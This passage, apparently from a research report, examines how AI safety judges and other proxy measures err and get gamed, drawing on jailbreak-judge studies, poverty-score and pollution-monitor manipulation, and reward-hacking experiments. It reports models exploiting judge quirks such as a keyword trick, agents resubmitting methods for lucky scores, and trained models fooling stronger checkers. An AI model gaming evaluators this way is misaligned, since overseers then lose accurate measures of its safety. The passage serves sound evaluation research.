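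For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy reported as 57% in one place and 53% in another. JailJudge also gives scores, so the researchers tested whether a different cut-off would help on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was between 48% and 64%, depending on the prompting method, so no cut-off would have made JailJudge accurate.

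Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Such a difference would violate exchangeability, but the evidence for any single pair of models is modest. Each combination of model and method has about 137 answers on average, so a gap of 13 points is only about twice its standard error.

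Agreement among the judges was a poor substitute for human labels. The researchers scored agreement from 0 (a two-two split) to 1 (all four judges agreed). On several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Their mistakes overlapped a great deal. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers where the other three judges were all wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, each judge would have been as accurate on those answers as it was overall. Adding more judges of this kind may therefore make a developer more confident in the results without making them more accurate.

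### What the coin-flip result means

The phrase "coin flip" probably understates how accurate the four judges would be across all answers, because people labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since most attempts produce an obvious refusal. But it excluded all the easy cases that StrongREJECT had correctly left unflagged, and the four judges would probably have got most of those right.

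In the running example, suppose a second judge also has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and experts test it only on the 670 outputs the first judge flagged. It correctly flags 90% of the 180 unsafe outputs. But both judges tend to wrongly flag the same safe outputs, and the second repeats 392 of the first's 490 false alarms. In a sample of these 670 outputs that is half unsafe and half safe, it would classify 90% of the unsafe outputs and 20% of the safe ones correctly, for an accuracy of 55%. Its accuracy across all 10,000 outputs is still 94.9%.

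The study is therefore strong evidence that these judges can't tell another judge's correct flags from its false alarms. It doesn't show that they are right only half the time across everything a model writes. It also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it didn't flag.

The paper gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The researchers also report fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which suggests that the counts are right and that only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. If the percentages are right instead, about 78% were correct. The paper also gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two counts add up to 6,642.

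The researchers correct published success rates by multiplying the share of requests for which a judge reported success by the share of flags that people confirmed. In one case, the prompting method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. Wrong flags inflate the success rate most when an evaluation counts a request as successful if the judge flags any one of many answers. A judge with a specificity of 95% has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless answers if its errors are independent. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the model fails, so a developer shouldn't apply the study's figures to a new model that fails more or less often.

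The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time. They chose these requests by how accurate the judges were on them, using the same labels, so some of the improvement may be luck. All four judges are also old. The newer evaluators in the AI Security Leaderboard agreed with people on 86% of responses before any labels were revised, though on a different selection of cases. The study is therefore more useful for learning how to test a judge than for estimating how accurate today's judges are.

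### A changed judge or a changed model

The judge can also change. A developer who rents a judge model from another company may not notice when the company updates it. If the safety scores then get worse, the cause could be the developer's model or the judge. Li's method can separate the two by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called *anchors*. Changes to the developer's model don't affect these old outputs, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves, the judge has changed.

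Li's test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each anchor that the gap has moved in a particular direction. For a bet that the judge has become more lenient or harsher, each new score multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (movement of the gap in the direction of the bet)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier scores only. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake rarely grows much. With five quality scores and two directions, there are ten series of bets, and the alarm goes off when any stake has grown a hundredfold. The chance that this ever happens with an unchanged judge is at most 10%, however often the developer looks. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

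A second test of the same kind monitors the new outputs. If this test raises an alarm first, the developer waits before attributing the change to the model, in case the test on the anchors raises one too. Li tried this by giving the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which made the model look worse. With a wait of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistants' answers and in all 120 runs on summaries of online posts.

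The method needs many anchors, however. When Li switched to a slightly more lenient version of the judge model, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one for every five new outputs detected the switch in every run on assistants' answers and in 83% of runs on summaries. Using 50 anchors and re-scoring one for every 20 outputs detected it in 7% of runs on both. Even with 200 anchors, detection on assistants' answers typically took about 500 outputs. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

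Li tested helpfulness and summary quality, not safety. For a judge of rare failures, most of the anchors should be safe outputs, because small changes in specificity do the most damage. A fall in specificity from 95% to 94% would produce about ten extra flags among 1,000 safe anchors, but usually none or one among 50. Scoring 1,000 anchors costs about $100 at the earlier price, so a developer can afford to score them all whenever it knows the judge or its instructions have changed. The human labels also need occasional review, because the developer's idea of what counts as unsafe may change.

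### How often to recalibrate

No fixed interval between surveys suits every case, as the censuses of Malawi and Mozambique show. A war, a drought or rapid construction is a better reason to run a new survey for a poverty map than the passing of a set number of years. But a ministry can't rely on the map to reveal such changes, so it also needs regular small surveys of randomly chosen places.

With an AI judge, it is easier to tell when to recheck the calibration. When the judge changes, the developer should have it score the anchors again. When the model changes, the anchors don't help, and experts need to label some of the model's new outputs. Checking the old error rates would take thousands of labels. It usually takes fewer to estimate the failure rate afresh, either with weighted PPI or by sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Neither method relies on the old calibration.

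## When people and firms respond to being measured

A calibration can go out of date much faster when the people it covers have a reason to change the result. A *responsive subject* is a person, firm or AI model that changes its behaviour because of the measurement. Villages on a wealth map have hardly responded in this way so far, for practical reasons that don't apply to every measurement.

### Why villages haven't reacted to the maps

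A family would lose more by removing a metal roof than it could expect to gain by looking poorer, and no village would dig up a paved road to qualify for aid. Families rarely know how the scores are calculated, and even the developers of a neural network couldn't give them a simple formula. Few payments have depended on the maps. Each score also covers a whole village or grid square, so a family that covered its roof with thatch would barely change the score and would have to share any gain with its neighbours.

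These conditions can change. Pettersson and colleagues propose a procedure for distributing aid, called SAFE, under which a neighbourhood's payment would depend partly on the map. Some map inputs, such as the phone data Chi and colleagues use, are also easier to change than a roof. If a government uses satellites to look for illegal logging, a landowner who learns the smallest clearing the satellites can detect can cut the forest in smaller patches.

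### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and a computer program turned about 24 answers on housing, utilities, education and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The government had piloted the questions in a 1993 survey, when nothing depended on the answers.

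Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people had recorded scores just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over the following years.

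To rule out Colombia's 1999 recession as the cause, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to independent household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score. They found no sharp drop at the cut-off. A recession would also have made people poorer on both sides of the cut-off.

Much of the evidence points to cheating by officials, though some families probably lied too, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all interviewed on the same day, had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Altogether, the researchers found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% were below the cut-off, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 survey. Most final scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever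 cheated had usually changed the answers before the program calculated the score, and checking the arithmetic would not have exposed them.

By a rough estimate, cheating changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. It cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover point out that the cheating may have done some good if some of these people were in need, but then the score was a poor measure of need to begin with.

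The program used what an official had typed about a roof, so a household could get a lower score without replacing it. A satellite photographs the roof itself, which makes this kind of cheating impossible. But researchers train and check the maps with surveys, and people can give false answers to those. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an Indonesian experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. If families hid possessions from a survey used to check a map, the map would appear to be wrong even if it had predicted their wealth correctly.

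### Clean air one day in six

In the United States, local governments and polluters found a way around expensive air pollution measurements, and cheap satellite data revealed this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether each county keeps fine particles in the air below legal limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal highway money. Most monitors draw air through a filter that staff must collect and analyse. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $41,000 a year if it runs every day and $21,000 if it runs every sixth day. Many sites therefore run every sixth day, on dates that the EPA publishes before the year begins.

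Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to measure pollution on the five days in every six when some monitors were off. The satellite estimates the particles in the air from their effect on sunlight. Around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, it recorded 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so little besides the monitoring schedule could explain the pattern. Zou found no such gap around sites that ran every day. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days when the monitors would have run.

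The gap varied with how polluted a county's air had recently been. It exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they usually know when their county is close to the limit. Many of them issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, probably too few to explain the whole gap.

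In Colombia, the scores fell while families stayed as rich as before, so the scores no longer reflected poverty accurately. In the United States, by contrast, the air really was cleaner on monitored days, and the monitors measured it correctly. The mistake was to assume that those days were typical. A six-day calendar is about as good as a random sample for covering weather and weekdays, but the polluters knew which days would be monitored.

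Combining the monitor's readings with the satellite's estimates can correct the error. Suppose a county's monitor averages 14.5 on monitored days, just under the limit of 15. The satellite's estimate, converted to the same units, averages 15.0 on those days, so it is 0.5 too high. The satellite's estimate is 7% higher on the other days, which brings its average over all days to 15.9. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 0.5 error from 15.9 to get 15.4, which is over the limit. The calculation works even though the monitored days are unusual, as long as the satellite's error is the same on the other days.

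Remote-sensing researchers usually check satellites against ground readings, which they call the "ground truth". Zou calls the reverse, checking ground readings against satellites, "space-truthing". This worked in Zou's study partly because no penalties depended on the satellite. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* argues that free satellite data avoid the cost and incentive problems that limit the ground network. Satellite data may develop incentive problems too if regulators start issuing fines based on them. The satellite in Zou's study passes over at about 10:30 every morning, so a factory could wait until the afternoon to pollute.

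More frequent monitoring also seems to help. Around sites that monitored every third day, the average gap was below 0.3% and could have been chance, although Zou found a response at the ones far from any daily monitor. Unannounced dates would help too, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random schedule is harder to administer.

### When faking pays

Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law. The theory of *strategic classification* makes this more precise by comparing what each person would gain from changing a scored feature with what the change would cost. If a metal roof reduces a family's grant by $50 and replacing it with thatch costs $200, the family will keep the roof. But telling an interviewer that the roof is thatch costs nothing, so some families will do that instead.

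Many features can change by degrees, such as the number of texts someone sends. The first few extra texts are easy, and each further one is more trouble. A simple model of this is

net gain = weight × change − ½ × cost × change²

where the weight is how much the payment rises per unit of the feature. The net gain is largest when

change = weight / cost

so people fake more when a feature has a high weight or is cheap to change. If everyone faked equally well, all scores would rise by the same amount and the payer could subtract it. The harm comes from differences between people, because a high score may then belong either to someone who deserves it or to someone who is good at faking.

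Suppose an app pays people according to their income, which it predicts from their texts and calls. When nobody fakes, the right payment rises by $2 for each standard deviation of texts and $1 for each standard deviation of calls, and the two are unrelated. At every income level, half of the users fake whenever it pays and the other half never do. The cost figure is 1 for texts and 16 for calls.

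With weights of 2 and 1, the fakers raise their texts by 2/1 = 2 standard deviations and their calls by only 1/16. This earns them an extra $4.06, nearly all of it from texts. If the app lowers every payment by half that amount to stay within its budget, the fakers still get $2.03 too much and everyone else gets $2.03 too little. The table compares these weights with two alternatives, adjusting payments in each case so that they are right on average.

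| Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Mean squared error if nobody fakes | Mean squared error if half fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.13 |
| 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Ignoring texts is almost as bad as trusting them fully, because they contain information about income. The middle row shows the best weights for a world with faking. They cut the weight on texts by about two fifths and hardly change the weight on calls. A moderate cut is effective because people then fake fewer texts and earn less for each one, so the gain from faking texts falls with the square of the weight, from $4.00 to $1.37.

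Companies often keep the formula secret instead and refit it from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, one of them highly predictive but easy to fake. The first fit gave that feature a weight of 3. People then faked it, which made it useless for prediction, and its weight fell to about zero in the next fit. Once people stopped faking it, it became predictive again and its weight went back to 3. Each formula fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as people responded to it. Frequent refitting therefore isn't enough if it doesn't account for how people will react.

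### Testing the weights in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the same paper, tested manipulation-resistant weights on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Kenyans often borrow through apps that set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of adults had a digital loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so their app paid participants based on their phone use instead.

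In some weeks, the app recorded normal behaviour and paid everyone the same. In others, it paid for one behaviour, such as sending texts or receiving calls, at a randomly chosen rate. People's responses showed how easily they could change each behaviour. The estimated cost figure was about 14 times as high for making a call as for sending a text. Some people also found it much easier to change their behaviour than others.

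In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as a certain type, such as high earners. Some knew only the goal, while others also saw the formula in plain language, such as 5 shillings more for every 10 calls, and had sliders for trying out different amounts of phone use. Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 online appendix describes the formula in more detail.

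The researchers compared a standard formula with one that took the cost of faking into account. For income, the standard formula deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. The resistant formula deducted only 0.11 cents, plus 0.12 for texts in the evening, which were somewhat harder to fake. The reward for making a call fell much less, from 0.63 to 0.54 cents. Over all the types that participants could imitate, the typical errors in the payments were:

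| Situation | Standard formula | Resistant formula |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for faking | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The resistant formula's error was 8 cents (2%) larger than the standard formula's when nobody had a reason to fake, and 51 cents (11%) smaller when people knew the formula. On these figures, the resistant formula is worth using if the chance that people will learn the formula is more than about 13%. Showing participants the standard formula increased its error by 23%. Switching to the resistant formula at the same time limited the increase to 9%.

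The experiment is good evidence that people game a formula they can see, and that anticipating this helps. It is weaker evidence of how much it would help elsewhere. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment, so both formulas were inaccurate. For income alone, the difference between them could easily have been due to chance. The model also predicted that the standard formula's error would reach $7.78 when people could see it, far above the actual $4.64, although its prediction for the resistant formula was close.

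Measuring the cost of faking also takes work, because the cost is hard to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and local staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for each behaviour. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, weights based on the predictions still improved the formula for income a good deal, but not the one for intelligence.

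### Stakes, knowledge and the cost of faking

Whether a calibration stays accurate once it is in use depends on what the people and firms being measured can gain from a different score, how much they know about getting one, and how much money or effort faking it would take.

More than 800 American sites measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but no legal limit applies to their readings. Zou found no difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days at these sites. In Colombia, local politicians stood to gain votes. The cliff at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. It was no larger there in interviews from the same months a year earlier.

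People can respond only to what they think the score rewards. Before Colombian officials had the formula, many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and local politicians arranged more interviews around elections. In Kenya, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants saw the formula, compared with 39% when they didn't. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to send more texts, which lowered their payment, although that estimate is imprecise.

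Keeping a formula secret works until somebody figures it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a con artist who spent months testing a lender's app with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Stricter enforcement can help people learn the system faster. In Chile, fish vendors who faced more checks for an endangered species learned how the inspectors worked and got better at evading them.

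How hard it is to fake a measurement depends on what someone has to change and for how long. Lying on a form is easier than living in a worse house, and a factory can cut its emissions for one day more easily than for a year. Counties with large pollution gaps tended to have many makers of wood products, an industry that often runs below full capacity and can probably move production from one day to another. The difficulty also depends on who does the faking, since one official can alter thousands of forms and one city government can ask every resident to drive less on a particular day. Scoring whole villages, as a wealth map does, therefore protects less against faking if a mayor has something to gain from a low score.

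A validation study done before anything depends on the score can't test for any of this. In Kenya, the standard formula looked slightly better than the resistant one until people had a reason to fake. A ministry that plans to base payments on a wealth map could first run a trial with real payments and see what people change. After that, it should keep surveying a random sample of villages on unannounced dates. It should also promise that the answers won't affect anyone's payments, and families would have to believe it.

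## What happens when models are trained or selected on the evaluator's score

An AI model can drift towards a judge's mistakes without deciding to, unlike the phone users in Kenya, who had to guess what the app rewarded and then choose to send more texts. The model's developer scores many outputs or versions with the judge and keeps or reinforces the ones that score well, including those the judge overrated by mistake. None of the conditions that have protected wealth maps so far applies here. The score determines which behaviour is kept, trying thousands of variations during training reveals what the score rewards, and a model can easily change its wording.

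### Picking the best of many

Selection alone is enough to make a score misleading. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models and a proxy score that has a correlation of 0.87 with their true quality, equivalent to a good wealth map's r² of 0.75. If both follow bell curves, the top-scoring candidate will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only 0.87 × 2.5 = 2.2 above it in true quality, with the difference due to luck. With 10,000 candidates the figures are about 3.9 and 3.3, so choosing from more candidates still finds a better model, but the score exaggerates its quality more. A developer who knows the correlation can correct for this, because selection hasn't changed how the proxy relates to true quality.

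The exaggeration can be large for rare failures. Suppose the developer in the running example trains 20 versions of the model, all with a true failure rate of 2%, and has the judge score 1,000 outputs from each. The judge flags 6.7% of outputs on average, but only about 5.2% from the luckiest version. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for the judge's known error rates, converts that 5.2% into an estimated failure rate of 0.3%. Scoring another 1,000 outputs from the chosen version would expose the mistake and cost about $100.

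Retesting the chosen version with the same judge doesn't help if the versions differ in style. If the judge's specificity varies between versions with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it will be almost 97% for the version with the fewest false alarms among 20. The judge will flag about 4.9% of that version's outputs however often the developer repeats the test, and the corrected failure rate will be below zero. The developer needs expert labels on that version's outputs to find out that it is no safer than the others.

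Repeated tries have a similar effect. A judge with 90% sensitivity has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20 unsafe outputs if its errors are independent, so someone who keeps generating outputs until the judge passes one will usually get an unsafe one through. Training on the judge's score also makes the model more likely to produce whatever got through.

### How training changes the judge's errors

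In a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, and the judge scores them. The training program then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

If the judge's errors are random, they mostly slow this down. Suppose an unflagged answer earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0. In the running example, a safe answer then earns 0.95 on average and an unsafe one 0.10. The difference, 0.85, is the same slope (sensitivity + specificity − 1) that shrinks differences between failure rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

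Errors that depend on something the model can put in its answer are much more harmful. In another experiment in the review, researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% with a normal checker. When a trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it, because trying to solve the task earned more reward. The damage depended on how much the trick added to the reward and how often the model used it before training, and a judge's overall error rate measures neither.

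The table shows how this could affect the running example. Suppose training also rewards helpfulness, so an unsafe answer that the judge misses gets a higher reward than a refusal. The model learns a style in which the judge flags only 10% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 200 | 600 |
| Unsafe outputs flagged | 180 | 60 |
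| Safe outputs flagged | 490 | 94 |
| Flagged share | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Failure rate, corrected with the old error rates | 2.0% | below 0 |

The failure rate has tripled, but the judge's figure has fallen by more than three quarters. The old calibration sample doesn't help because it contains no outputs in the new style. An audit of 500 new outputs would find about 30 unsafe ones, of which the judge had flagged three.

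A judge's average agreement with experts is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the highest-scoring answers matters most, because training moves the model towards them, and contrasts this with earlier analyses, which used a proxy's overall error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reasoned before scoring did better in validation than judges that answered directly, but often lost that lead when researchers trained models on their scores.

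### Two scores during training

Researchers can see when a proxy fails by tracking it during training alongside a more trusted score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their proxies were reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large one.

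The trusted score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two curves fitted the results:

- best of *n*: true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the original ones. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for 100 answers. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose that curve's form using up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

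The two constants roughly correspond to the two effects. Selecting on bell-shaped noise lowers α, but if that were the only effect, the true score would still rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the true score, and therefore β, mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

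More labels also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per request. The best achievable true gain grew roughly with

√(smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence. Ten times as many labels therefore support a choice among about ten times as many answers. But by the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the best gain by only about 40%. The researchers tested selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and haven't yet tested the formula on models they actually trained against the proxy.

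Newer experiments use language models as judges during real training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge rewarded each answer for meeting the criteria in a rubric. The judge was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three frontier models checked the results but was not used in training.

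Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so tracking it would not have shown when to stop training.

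Using a stronger judge didn't fix the problems with the rubric. When the panel of three models applied the rubric to medical answers from the run with the stronger judge, it rated the trained model higher on 85.8% of questions. When the panel compared overall quality without the rubric, it rated the untrained model higher on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and very little was for penalising errors. Even perfect agreement on these criteria wouldn't have prevented this, because they defined a good answer poorly.

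The decline can also begin much earlier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon. On 320 other questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes.

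These experiments measured the quality of answers, not their safety. Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### AI agents that optimise safety scores

Training on safety scores can turn out better than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw the resulting scores. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

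For each failure, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. The combined score was a geometric mean, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The agents never saw the test questions or learned which benchmark the researchers had held back. The researchers also tested the best methods with Petri, the automated auditing tool described earlier, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

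The gains held on measures the agents had not optimised. For all ten failures, the method with the best combined score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri is the cleaner test. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvement also carried over to the larger models. These results show that the agents made real progress, but beating an untrained model is a fairly low standard and doesn't show that the optimised scores were accurate.

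Having several benchmarks was important because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one. A method that has to work against several kinds of jailbreak can't rely on a quirk of one test, so varied benchmarks make a good score harder to fake.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but selection favoured the agents because their figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported result.

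In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 directly optimised the Petri scores of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was the target here rather than an independent check, as it was in the first experiment, the 65% is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

The approach also requires a benchmark for the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research involves hard-to-check tasks, on which agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Such errors could leave a developer confident in an unsafe model.

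### The developer's own use of the score

Developers respond to scores too, even when they never train on them. They can change a model's instructions, filter its training data, or release whichever version scores best. A developer has a lot to gain from a good published score, and usually knows exactly how the judge works because it wrote the judge's instructions. It can also easily try more versions in private. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares exploitation through training, selection and prompts. In one of its examples, an exploited judge passed 100% of 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% for an honest baseline.

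Much of this tuning is useful, because fixing the failures a judge finds makes the model safer in the tested situations. The published score is misleading only if readers take it as a measure of safety in untested situations. Similarly, American air pollution really was lower on monitored days, so readings from those days understated pollution on other days.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents repeatedly adjusted programs for processing Quran recitations to reduce an error score. The agents knew that a held-out test would follow, but all five runs still did worse on it, and their ranking changed. The run with the lowest optimised error, 0.0075, had an error of 0.087 on the held-out test, slightly worse than another run whose error rose from 0.044 to 0.080. A third run's error rose from 0.045 to 0.588.

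A safety report should state how many versions of the model the developer compared and whether the developer used the published score to choose among them. If so, the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck, and the developer can correct for this by scoring new outputs from it. Experts can then audit some of those outputs to find out whether the evaluator's errors have changed.

### Evaluators kept out of training

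When an evaluator's scores aren't used in training or selection, a model gains nothing from scoring well on it, and the training process gets no information about the evaluator's errors. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both relied on a held-out evaluator of this kind. This works only if the held-out evaluator makes different mistakes from the one used in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them.

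A developer also has to avoid selecting or training on the held-out score. Looking at it once before release does little harm, but using it to choose the best of 50 versions makes it a selection score, and feeding its results back into training makes it a target. Occasionally using a trusted checker during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the experiments with planted tricks, using one at every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a temporary one. Preventing a collapse took a trusted check every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

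Another approach keeps the same judge but makes each trick raise the reward less often. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is missing. For their largest model, removing half of the criteria raised the trusted score late in training by two points in medicine and seven in science. But the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

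### New labels after each round

A developer can use new expert labels to measure the model's failure rate or to train the judge, but needs separate labels for each, because labels used to train the judge can't then measure its errors. An expert audit of random outputs from the newly trained model gives a correct failure rate, regardless of how that training has affected the judge's accuracy. Training the judge on expert labels can teach it to recognise the tricks the model has learned. This makes it harder to fake a good score, at least until the model finds another trick, but doesn't change how much the model gains from a high score.

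Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling and retraining on a small language model, using a larger reward model instead of people to provide the labels. The gap between the proxy and trusted scores narrowed, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Keeping the labels from all rounds and restarting from the original model each time worked best. New labels often failed to repair a model that had already learned to exploit the proxy when training continued from it.

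The curve for reinforcement learning is consistent with diminishing returns from adding rounds of training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the true gain, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. New labels also don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from selecting on noise.

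Patching a judge has similar limits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on meaningless answers it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found answers that the patched judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Stopping when the scores part

A developer can also stop training when the trusted score stops rising, which gives the model less time to learn what the judge gets wrong. Yang and colleagues scored their models every 20 steps with both the training judge and a more expensive, trusted one. Without their change to the rubric, the trusted medical score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. In science, the trusted score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided both losses.

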